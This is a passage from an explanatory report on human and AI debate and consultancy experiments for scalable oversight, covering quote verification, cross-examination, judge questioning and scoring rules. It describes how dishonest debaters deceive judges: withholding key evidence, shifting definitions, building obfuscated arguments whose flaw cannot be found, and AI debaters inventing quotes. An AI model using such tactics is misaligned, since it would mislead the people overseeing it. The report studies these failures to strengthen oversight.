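The single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that excerpts help judges. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. The experiment compared judges who had only the story, judges who also had the writers' snippets, and judges who had the story, snippets and arguments.

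Their chart shows how many of the three judges got each question right in each condition. Judges did best with snippets but no arguments, and worst with the passage alone. This holds whether a question counts as correct when all three judges were right or when at least two were. Parrish and colleagues give percentages only for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers chose the wrong answer. They used data from QuALITY to find a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers, one that unhurried readers had considered the best distractor, or one that fit both descriptions.

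| How the researchers chose the wrong answer | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It met both criteria (about half of the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It had fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Only unhurried readers had picked it out | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy in every group, by 3.8 to 9.8 points. Parrish and colleagues don't report the sizes of the two smaller groups, but the first group contains about half of the questions, so the overall gain must have been between about five and eight points. Adding arguments then lowered accuracy by two or three points overall.

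The paper reports no significance test for the gain from snippets, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The published dataset covers 1,472 questions with three judges each, or about 4,400 decisions per condition. If those decisions were independent, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than two points. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the same people judged many questions and their decisions were not fully independent. Snippets still meet this report's standard for having measurably raised accuracy. The small drop with arguments is less certain, but a sample this large would have shown a sizeable benefit from arguments if there were one.

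### Snippets as a search aid

The gain may have come partly from help with searching, which would be useful even if the snippets themselves proved nothing. Most of the stories were about 5,000 words long, too long to read in 90 seconds, so a judge with only the passage had to guess where the answer might be. When a judge clicked on a snippet, the software scrolled to that part of the passage and highlighted it, so the judge could read the sentences around a place that a careful reader had selected.

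The time judges took fits this explanation. They were faster as well as more accurate with snippets, taking a median of 54 seconds, compared with 69 seconds with the passage alone. Judges who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the snippets had been significantly more accurate than those who said they hadn't. Accuracy did not differ significantly by whether judges said they had read the arguments. But people who read snippets may also be more careful in other ways, so the survey is weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions.

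Snippets can also mislead judges. Each additional snippet beside an answer made judges 2.8 points more likely to choose it without arguments and 4.2 points more likely with them. A writer could attach up to three snippets, so a dishonest writer could gain votes by adding more. The 2023 rules limited this tactic by giving both debaters the same number of characters for quotes, although a debater could still split that allowance into many short quotes.

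The 2023 judges couldn't click through to the story, so they couldn't check a quote's context themselves. Quotes might therefore have helped them less than snippets helped the 2022 judges. But quotes were also their only direct evidence about the story, so quotes might have helped them more.

A pilot for the two-turn experiment came closer to these conditions. Its judges first answered using either snippets alone or snippets and arguments, and saw the passage only for their final judgment. This could have shown what arguments add to snippets when the judge can't see the passage, but Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to choose judges and set time limits, and published the response times but not the accuracy. They left the passage-only condition out of the main experiment because they considered the benefit of snippets already established.

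### Why more quotation is not enough

Judges saw more of the text in consultancy than in debate but were less accurate, so their accuracy did not depend only on how much they saw. Michael and colleagues counted only quoted text that hadn't already appeared in the same session. Human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together. Quotes made up about 40% of what consultants wrote and 27% of what debaters wrote. Consultancies also lasted longer, so judges saw an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates.

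The sessions with GPT-4 also suggest that how much is quoted matters less than who is quoting and why. GPT-4 consultants quoted 169 new characters per round, less than half as much as human consultants, but judges were right slightly more often with GPT-4. It was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges often recognized them as wrong without much evidence from the story.

A consultancy about "The Cool War" shows how a judge can see a lot of text and still miss the important part. Early on, the consultant, who was arguing for the wrong answer, typed out the line about Pashkov pocketing the invoice but didn't highlight it. The line seems unimportant unless the judge also knows that Pashkov left the invoice in a stolen car, which makes it evidence of a plan. The consultant never revealed that. The consultant also said that guards had arrested the Cubans with weapons, but left out the Cubans'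 claim that someone had framed them.

The judge eventually refused to accept any more unhighlighted quotes and asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and added that the consultant could be hiding evidence. In the debate on the same question, the honest debater supplied the missing lines by the third round.

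Verification prevents forged quotes, but it doesn't make anyone present the key evidence. The researchers found that in 52% of the wrong decisions in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

Michael and colleagues suggest another reason debaters needed fewer quotes. A judge has no reason to trust a consultant's unsupported claim, so the consultant has to give evidence from the story. In a debate, a claim that the opponent can't refute becomes more credible even without a quote.

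The explanation is plausible, especially for claims about what a story leaves out. A debater who says that a story contains no bounty hunters risks having the opponent quote a passage that mentions one, while a consultant has no opponent to do so. According to advice from the researchers' group discussions, a dishonest consultant whom the judge asks for evidence of the other answer can say that there isn't any.

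But the researchers didn't test the explanation, and consultants may have quoted more because judges demanded more. The same discussions advised judges to press consultants for a lot of evidence, since nobody else would provide it. The difference between 402 and 362 characters is also small. The extra quotes didn't make up for the missing opponent, but the researchers varied the number of experts, not the amount of quotation, so the figures don't show what would happen if debaters could quote more.

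Michael and colleagues see it as a good sign that debates reveal so little of the story. A judge who has seen 3.5% of it has read about 1,000 characters, or one long paragraph. If debaters can settle a question with so little text, debate might also work for questions about far more material than any judge could read. They add that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from many examples, may not fit into a few quotes.

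### What happens without verified quotes

None of the four human-only experiments removed quote verification while keeping the passage hidden. The 2023 judges all had verified quotes, in both debate and consultancy. The 2022 judges could find the snippets in the passage themselves, and OpenAI's physics debates had no source text to quote from.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had large language models (LLMs) debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't see. Software compared each quote with the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the researchers instructed judges to trust only verified quotes. In one test, GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, played both the debaters and the judge, and the debaters could use only quotes, only arguments, or both.

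In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues explain that experts defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when they don't have to quote, and that any prose of their own helps them persuade the judge. They kept the arguments in their other tests because a mixture of quotes and arguments is more natural for people to read.

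The result agrees with the 2022 finding that arguments add nothing to well-chosen excerpts. However, it comes from an AI judge, and people may be better at recognizing a misleading argument. It also doesn't isolate the effect of verification, since the debaters in the arguments-only condition couldn't quote at all. Isolating it would require comparing quotes checked by the software with unchecked quotes.

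Khan and colleagues also used human judges, who were right in 88% of debates, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. These judges always had verified quotes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the quotes contributed. The researchers read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common fault was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotes.

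Labeling quotes as verified or unverified helps only if the judge pays attention to the labels. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, some AI debaters invented quotes, and weaker debaters did so more often. AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite being instructed not to, and the researchers revised the instructions to reduce the problem. They describe this misplaced trust as a bias of AI judges and give no comparable measurement for people. The human judge of the "Cool War" consultancy clearly cared whether quotes were verified, but that is one person in one session.

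Researchers could easily remove the highlighting from finished debates and show them to new judges. This would measure how much judges rely on the highlighting, but not how verification affects what debaters write, because those debaters knew they couldn't pass off an invented quote as verified. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to tell debaters in advance that nobody will check their quotes. Verification probably matters most in consultancy, where no opponent can point out a forgery.

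## Judges' questions and cross-examination between debaters

Verified quotes show the judge only the passages a debater chose to quote, so someone has to ask questions if the judge wants another passage or doesn't follow the argument. In the 2023 NYU experiment, the judge questioned the debaters between rounds (judge interaction). In OpenAI's cross-examination, the debaters questioned each other out of the judge's sight, and the judge saw only the answers that a debater chose to show. OpenAI added cross-examination to stop dishonest debaters from changing what they meant by a word whenever an opponent challenged them.

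### Evasion in free-text debates

OpenAI's early debaters could write anything within a character limit. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that judges struggled to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered. Often each debater repeated their most compelling point in slightly different words.

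More careful judges would not have solved the problem. Barnes gave Filan the example of someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. A listener who doesn't know physics can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The physicists can, so Barnes wanted rules that let the debaters, rather than the judge, decide where to look.

### Narrowing the debate to one claim

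The team adopted a recursive format, in which each round is about a single disputed point from the round before. A round goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write at the same time. Each supports their position with two to four claims, within 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to the opponent's claims, or to the way they fit together, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections against them.
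4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.

The debate ends when nobody contests an objection or after a maximum number of rounds. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it, and whoever wins that dispute wins the whole debate.

The team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, so that the rules would have to work even with the worst choice. Barnes described a later version to Filan in which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains those points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who searches a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake. Losing points also discourages debaters from pursuing pointless questions to force a draw.

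Under these rules, a debater can't escape by changing the subject. But the 250-character limit leaves little room to define terms, and dishonest debaters began to exploit that.

### The primes "between 5 and 10"

Barnes and colleagues use a debate about prime numbers to explain the problem. The dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this by saying there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, without saying whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

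| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | Are there two? | Does adding the three primes up to 5 give a correct total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because 5 counts twice |
| 5 is not included | 7 | No | Yes, once the count is corrected |

The argument fails under either meaning. But the dishonest debater can say that 5 is included if the honest debater contests the count, and that it isn't if the honest debater contests the addition. The judge decides only the narrow dispute at the end and may not notice that the same words had to mean something else earlier.

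This is a version of the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a strong claim but retreats to a weaker one when challenged. It also came up in the real debates, where one dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the total displacement hasn't necessarily increased, so the water doesn't necessarily spill. If the iceberg includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase at all.

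An honest debater could point this out, but doing so took many characters, and judges found the explanation hard to follow. Judges also couldn't simply rule against vague debaters, because honest debaters were sometimes vague too. Asking the opponent for a definition didn't reliably help, because by then the opponent knew which definition would be convenient.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

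Barnes told Filan that she had wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might use. There were far too many possible claims for this to work. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, solved this by suggesting questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what came later.

With AI debaters, developers can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can use up to 200 characters to ask that copy what the statement meant, and the answer has the same limit. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that part. The opponent can repeat the question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times, and pick one answer to show the judge.

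In the example about primes, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs >, < and =. The copy answers that it means numbers greater than 5 and up to 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater contests the count and shows the judge the definition. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have contested the addition instead.

The copies might also give different definitions, and the honest debater can then show the judge the contradiction. If the copies refuse to commit, the honest debater can show the judge that instead. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't convincingly rely on it later.

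One weakness is that the questioner chooses which answer to show the judge. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest debater words an answer badly 5% of the time. A dishonest opponent who questions ten independent copies of that debater has about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and can then show the judge that answer alone. This suggests that judges should see all the answers, or at least know how many there were.

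### What cross-examination adds in theory

The 2018 proposal showed that ideal debaters could settle any question in the class PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

The proof uses the same idea as the example about primes. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation so large that they can't write out its state. The dishonest debater describes the halfway state vaguely, then adjusts the description to defend whichever half of the computation the opponent attacks. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for any single digit of the halfway state. The copy can't adjust its answer to the attack, so the dishonest debater in effect has to commit to one exact state. If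 the final result is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and the honest debater can attack that half.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that each knows how the other will answer, which is more plausible for two copies of one AI system than for two people.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that cross-examination might leave the game without an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither debater would want to change. A debater wants its copies to agree with each other while remaining unpredictable to its opponent. But the opponent is a copy too, so whatever lets the debater's copies agree may also let the opponent predict them. OpenAI told judges to assume that one debater is honest, and its rationale depended on neither debater having an incentive to abandon honesty. Without an equilibrium, it is less clear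 that training would settle on honest play.

### Two substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team devised two substitutes. One was good-faith backtracking. If Alice asks Bob what he meant in the second round and his answer surprises her, they return to that round. Bob confirms what he means, and they replay the debate from there, with Alice free to contest a different part of his argument. If they reach the end without going back again, each has correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as committing to those answers in advance.

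A losing debater could keep going back and never let the debate finish. The team accepted having to rely on good faith because it was only imitating something developers could easily do with AI systems.

The other substitute used teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. As they write, both can add notes on what they mean, which the debaters can read but the judge can't. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, she can challenge him:

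1. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes up to the disputed statement, then answers Alice's question about it.
2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and sees both answers, without knowing who wrote which.
3. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

If Bob has kept to his original meaning and written clear notes, his partner should give much the same answer, while Alice's partner has to guess. This should make it easier to spot when Bob has changed his meaning to suit the debate.

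Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method when they published it. In the comments, a reader pointed out a serious flaw. A random guess is right half the time, so a team that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of convincing the judge should challenge immediately, whether or not anyone has changed their meaning. This holds even if a wrong guess loses the debate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a simpler version in which the partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the cross-examination questions.

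The team wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", based on several examples from its own debates, but gave no accuracy figures with and without it. None of the NYU experiments used cross-examination, so none of the four human-only experiments measured its effect on human judges.

The examples are good evidence that cross-examination deals with shifting definitions. But the team soon found another cause of judges' errors that cross-examination could not fix.

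### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and a faulty step that neither debater can find. Barnes came across one while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction the distances must be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't identify the mistake.

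In the recursive format, the honest debater has to say which claim is false. Cross-examination doesn't help find it, because the dishonest debater's meaning is already clear and the copies give consistent answers. A debater can sincerely defend each step without knowing which one is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such an argument for any false conclusion F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim must be false, since F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true by the rules of formal logic. Neither debater knows which claim is false.

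The dishonest debater can then defend either claim in the same way, using another uncertain statement. Each step doubles the number of claims, but only one of them is false. An honest debater who has to guess which of two claims to pursue has a 50% chance of being right each time, so the chance of reaching the false claim after ten steps is 1 in 1,024. The judge will almost certainly examine a true claim and rule for the dishonest debater.

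The judge can't reject arguments just because they are too complicated to check, since correct arguments can be just as long. A dishonest debater can also say, "I know there's a mistake in there somewhere, but I can't find it." The honest debater in the pipe example had a simpler argument about perpetual motion, and a judge might have preferred it. But the judge would then be comparing whole arguments, which the recursive format was meant to make unnecessary.

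Barnes and Christiano thought that dishonest debaters could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written several examples, looked them over and concluded that someone with practice could probably construct such arguments well. They hadn't measured how often these arguments deceived judges, or systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws.

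Obfuscated arguments didn't seem to be a significant problem in the 2023 NYU debates, according to Michael and colleagues. This may be because the questions were about stories, and when a debater misrepresents a scene, the opponent can usually find it and quote it. A long chain of physical reasoning has no text to check it against. Michael and colleagues suggest watching for obfuscated arguments in debates on harder questions.

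Theorists have since proposed a debate protocol meant to avoid the problem. It assumes that small changes in the probabilities fed into a computation don't greatly change its result.

### Judges' questions in the 2023 debates

NYU went back to free text and gave the judge a turn in every round. The judge could write up to 750 characters to ask questions, explain their understanding of the debate, or tell a debater what still needed to be proved. The debaters could see the judge's current probabilities for the two answers.

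In the debate about "The Cool War", the honest debater quoted the decisive evidence in response to the judge's questions. The judge asked whether the "fat little Russian" whom the arrested Cubans blamed was Pashkov, and the debater found a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. The judge still didn't understand how buying weapons had led to the arrests, so the debater quoted, for the first time, the passages about the invoice in the stolen car.

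The debater had known about the invoice from the start, or could have found it, but had not realised that the judge needed it. Michael and colleagues saw the same problem in pilot debates without judge interaction in autumn 2022. They attribute it to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing something. Honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been and ended debates too early.

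Judges in the pilots were also sometimes confused about basic points that nobody cleared up. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had refuted a claim to the judge's satisfaction, so a dishonest opponent could keep drawing them back into arguing about it.

These observations explain how questions could help, but they don't measure how much. Michael and colleagues published neither accuracy figures for the pilots nor a count of the debates that went wrong in each way. The first participants were the researchers, who were still adjusting other rules, such as the character limits.

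The pilots also let a debate continue until both debaters agreed to stop, whereas in the main experiment the judge decided when to end it. Giving judges control of the length might therefore have prevented some of the early endings, even if judges couldn't ask questions. Similarly, debaters might have stopped repeating themselves if they had seen the judge's probabilities, even without questions.

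A better test would give judges in both groups the same control over length and let only one group ask questions. The closest comparison is in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where the debaters were AI systems. For both debate and consultancy, human judges decided static sessions, which they could only read, and interactive sessions, in which they could also question the debaters.

It makes sense to test debate and consultancy separately. Judges' questions may add little in a debate, where the opponent is already looking for weaknesses, but in a consultancy only the judge can challenge the expert. Michael and colleagues say that judge interaction made consultancy a stronger and more realistic baseline. If interaction helped consultancy more than debate, the ten-point advantage they found for debate would have been larger without it.

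### Questioning a dishonest consultant

Judges could question consultants, but they often failed to get the truth from a dishonest one. In 13 of the 25 human consultancies they judged wrongly (52%), they could not extract the key evidence.

Only a dishonest consultant has a reason to hide this evidence. About half of the consultants were dishonest, and they deceived the judge 40% of the time, or roughly 19 times. The judge's failure to extract the evidence therefore contributed to about two thirds of these deceptions. The researchers classified only the wrong decisions, so we don't know how often judges missed the key evidence but still chose correctly. The researchers do say that careful questioning brought out the right evidence in some consultancies.

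The participants discussed how to question consultants more effectively. Their main recommendations were:

| What the judge should do | How it might help |
|---|---|
| Ask for the text around a quote, giving the position numbers | The consultant has less freedom to choose what the judge sees |
| Ask for passages from parts of the story the consultant hasn't covered, even at random, and ask what they mean | A dishonest consultant may contradict earlier claims |
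| Ask for evidence against the other answer | The consultant can't simply say that the story contains no evidence for it |
| Describe how the other answer could be true and ask the consultant to respond | The consultant has to look harder for evidence against it, so the judge has more chances to expose a lie |

They also recommended asking for a long quote from the beginning of the story and another from the end. The judge in the "Cool War" consultancy asked for both and still chose the wrong answer.

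A consultant can quote 500 characters per turn, or about 1.8% of an average story. If a judge requested ten different passages at random, the judge would have about an 18% chance of seeing a decisive line that appears only once. Such requests might still deter a consultant from inventing events that many parts of the story contradict.

Asking for the text around a quote seems more promising, because when a consultant takes a line out of context, the judge knows where to look. But evidence for the other answer may be far from that line. In "The Cool War", for example, the line about disturbances near the United States comes much earlier than the passage where Pashkov leaves the invoice in the car.

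Consultants could adapt to these tactics. The participants, who took turns as judges and experts, suggested that dishonest consultants appear cooperative when the judge became suspicious. They also advised judges to hide their frustration and not to trust a consultant just for engaging with their questions.

GPT-4 was easier to question than human consultants were. When it defended a wrong answer, judges could sometimes get it to reveal the right one by asking for a summary of the whole story or asking about the other answer. They also learned to be suspicious when its quotes had little to do with its argument. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies in which GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, compared with about 60% when a person did. They did worse, at 74%, when GPT-4 defended the correct answer, perhaps because they couldn't rule out that it was hiding something.

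Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gave itself away partly because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. A model trained to win debates might not make the same mistakes, so judges shouldn't count on these questions to keep working.

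## Scoring rules, stopping and the option to abstain

A judge who can keep asking questions has to decide when to stop and how confident to be in the answer. In the 2023 NYU experiment, judges stated probabilities and earned a score that fell with every extra round. In the 2022 two-turn experiment, judges could decline to answer, and their bonuses depended on their stated confidence.

### The 2023 score

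Michael and colleagues scored each decision with this formula:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

The base-2 logarithm is 0 for a probability of 100%, −1 for 50% and −2 for 25%, so the best possible score is zero. The rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer leaves only 1% for the correct one, and scores −6.64 before any deduction for length.

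Judges' scores included a penalty for longer debates because debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as they did. Debaters' scores used the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, with no penalty for length. With such a penalty, a debater who expected to lose might have argued badly to end the debate sooner.

While judges set their probabilities, a bar chart showed the score they would get if each answer turned out to be correct. The researchers paid judges by the hour, regardless of their scores, and asked them to aim for a high average on a leaderboard.

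### Why honest reporting is optimal

Suppose a judge believes answer A has a 70% chance of being correct. Reporting 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or −0.88. Reporting 50% gives −1.00, reporting 90% gives −1.10, and reporting 99% gives −2.00.

The same holds for any belief. If the judge believes A with probability q and reports p, the average score is

q × log₂(p) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − p).

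The judge's average score rises as p approaches q and is highest when p = q. Michael and colleagues prove that the average loss from reporting p instead of q equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. This is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. The charge for length doesn't affect the result because, by the time the judge decides, it is the same whatever they report.

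Some scoring rules reward judges for overstating their confidence. If judges earned the probability they had given to the correct answer, a judge who was 70% sure would average 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

Michael and colleagues add that judges had no reason to misreport their beliefs during the debate either. This seems too strong, because only the final probabilities counted towards the score and the debaters could see the earlier ones. A convinced judge could have reported 50% to make a debater produce more evidence.

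### When another round is worth the charge

A calibrated judge, whose stated probabilities match how often they are right, can work out whether to continue. At 90% confidence, stopping gives an average score of −0.47. Another round deducts 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the average score before that deduction above −0.42, which corresponds to about 91.5% confidence. At 50% confidence, the average score is −1, and another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects to reach more than about 63%.

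A calibrated judge can expect the next round to make them more confident in one answer or the other, but not in a particular answer. A judge who is 90% sure of A and already expects to be 91.5% sure of it after the next round should be 91.5% sure now. If the judge is instead 90% sure of A and expects to end up 91.5% sure of either answer, there is about a 98% chance that it will be A and about a 2% chance that they will switch to B.

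It may be easier to estimate the chance that the next round will settle the question completely. The last column of the table shows how high that chance must be to justify the charge, assuming the judge otherwise learns nothing from the round.

| Confidence now | Average score from stopping | Confidence needed after one more round | Chance needed that the round settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|
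| 50% | −1.00 | 63% | 5% |
| 70% | −0.88 | 74% | 6% |
| 90% | −0.47 | 91.5% | 11% |
| 95% | −0.29 | 96% | 17% |
| 99% | −0.08 | 99.7% | 62% |

By this calculation, judges should usually continue unless they are very sure or the debaters have nothing left to add. Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 for roughly this reason. They noted that for a judge who is 90% confident, even a two-point rise in confidence would offset the penalty.

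### What judges actually scored

A judge who reported 50% for each answer at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. On average, judges did better than this in human debates (−0.89) but worse in human consultancies (−1.24), GPT-4 debates (−1.20) and GPT-4 consultancies (−1.16).

Michael and colleagues also estimated how much judges learned per round, in bits. One bit takes a judge from being undecided between two answers to being certain of the correct one. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits from a round of human debate, more than the 0.05-bit penalty for each round. In the other three conditions, they gained 0.01 bits or less per round. After discussing the GPT-4 sessions, the participants advised judges who weren't learning much to consider stopping with low confidence.

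The penalty for extra rounds, to which the researchers attribute the scores below −1, explains only part of the low score in human consultancy. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty averaged at most 0.20. Without it, judges would still have averaged about −1.04. They chose the correct answer 74% of the time, and a judge with that accuracy who always reported 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. The difference must come largely from judges who were confident and wrong.

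### Debates that ended too early

Judges decided 24 human debates wrongly. They stopped after a single round in six of these and immediately after changing sides in two. In all eight, the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning behind the decision. Judges also decided 25 human consultancies wrongly, two of them after a single round and one immediately after changing sides.

One debate was about "The Avenger", a story that opens with Robert, a superhuman created to fight alien invaders, killing his creator, Peter. The question was what the reader can understand about this scene by the end of the story. The correct answer was that Robert feels emotional about the killing despite being logical, and the wrong answer was that he has given himself over completely to cold logic. The honest debater quoted the first paragraph, where a tear runs down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted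 a later speech in which Robert calls himself a being of logic.

One judge complained that the honest debater was relying on early information, remarked that there was "likely to be no follow up", and stopped with 70% on the wrong answer. But the question was about the opening scene, so the answer depended on early information. The honest debater could have pointed this out in another round.

Michael and colleagues describe this as a highly confident mistake, though 70% is fairly modest. The decision to stop seems worse than the probability, because at 70% another round would have been worth the scoring penalty if it had even a 6% chance of settling the question.

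The judge of the debate about "The Cool War" was in the same position after one round and would have scored −1.74 before deductions by stopping there. Two more rounds led the judge to the correct answer, for a deduction of only 0.10.

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the researchers had not allowed for when they set the charge. This is plausible, because participants logged in when they could and rounds could be days apart. In "The Cool War", the judge apologised for having misread the first round "last week". A judge returning after several days has to reread the debate and remember what was in dispute, and the only reward is a slightly better average on a leaderboard.

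They propose requiring at least one more round after the first round and after any change of sides, and strengthening the incentive to be right. They call these errors easy to fix but tested neither measure.

If an extra round had corrected all eight mistakes, accuracy in human debates would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some judges would have kept their wrong answer, and in other debates the extra round might have persuaded a judge to abandon the correct one. Michael and colleagues don't report how many judges stopped after one round and were right, so it isn't clear that early decisions were wrong more often than late ones.

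In later experiments with AI debaters, Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both fixed debates at three rounds, so judges couldn't stop earlier. Neither team compared fixed lengths with lengths chosen by the judge. Debaters who know which round is last can use it to make claims that nobody can answer, as in the 2022 experiments, so Michael and colleagues recommend keeping debates open-ended.

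### How well confidence matched accuracy

Because the 2023 judges stated probabilities, the researchers could check their calibration. They grouped final decisions into ten-point bands of stated probability, compared the average probability in each band with the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more decisions. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 0.11 (11 percentage points) in human debate and 0.17 in human consultancy.

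Some of the difference may be noise. With only 154 debates and 96 consultancies, several bands contain few decisions, and even a perfectly calibrated judge would show some error. To get more data in each band, Michael and colleagues also plotted the probabilities that judges gave at every turn. Below 90%, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Between 90% and 100%, they were overconfident in all four conditions.

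When judges of human debates ended at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. The logarithmic score penalizes this overconfidence. A judge who is right 88% of the time averages −0.53 when reporting 88% confidence and −0.81 when reporting 99%. The difference is larger than the penalty for five extra rounds.

Overconfidence can also make a judge stop too soon. A judge who claims to be 99% sure will rarely think another round is worth the penalty. If the judge's true chance of being right is 88%, another round is worth it when it has about a 9% chance of settling the question. Some judges may have stopped early because they overestimated their own reliability, even if they didn't mind the effort. This doesn't explain the "Avenger" judge, who reported only 70% confidence.

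All the 2023 judges had the same scoring rule, so these figures don't show whether the rule improved calibration. They do suggest that an opposing debater helps, as do experiments with AI debaters. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. When the researchers discarded the least confident decisions, accuracy was higher in debate at every cut-off they used.

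*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% gives 0.25. Human judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy, where they were often overconfident. Judges in consultancy would have scored better by always reporting 50%, as in the 2023 consultancies.

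Good calibration would matter most in debates that a judge can't follow. Michael and colleagues hope that a judge faced with an argument too complex to assess will report low confidence rather than be confidently wrong. This requires high confidence to be reliable, but their judges were worst calibrated when their confidence was high.

### Paying judges to abstain

In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues assigned a bonus or a deduction to each position on the judges' seven-point slider and changed the amounts partway through.

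| Slider position | Original bonus | Later bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, fully confident | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Correct answer, moderately confident | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Correct answer, slightly confident | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
| Abstain | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
| Wrong answer, slightly confident | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Wrong answer, moderately confident | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Wrong answer, fully confident | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

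This works like a coarse version of the logarithmic score, because each position pays best over a certain range of beliefs. Parrish and colleagues designed the original bonuses so that judges gained by answering if they were at least 60% sure, and raised that threshold to 75% with the later bonuses. The break-even points calculated from the bonuses are about 57% and 71%.

The researchers made the change because judges were expressing more confidence than expected. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. So besides changing the payments, the researchers told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task and that abstaining was far better than being wrong, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often.

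Judges then abstained much more. The table gives their judgments before the counter-arguments, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| What judges had | Bonus rule | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, snippets and arguments | Original | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Passage, snippets and arguments | Later | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
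| Passage and snippets | Original | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Passage and snippets | Later | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |

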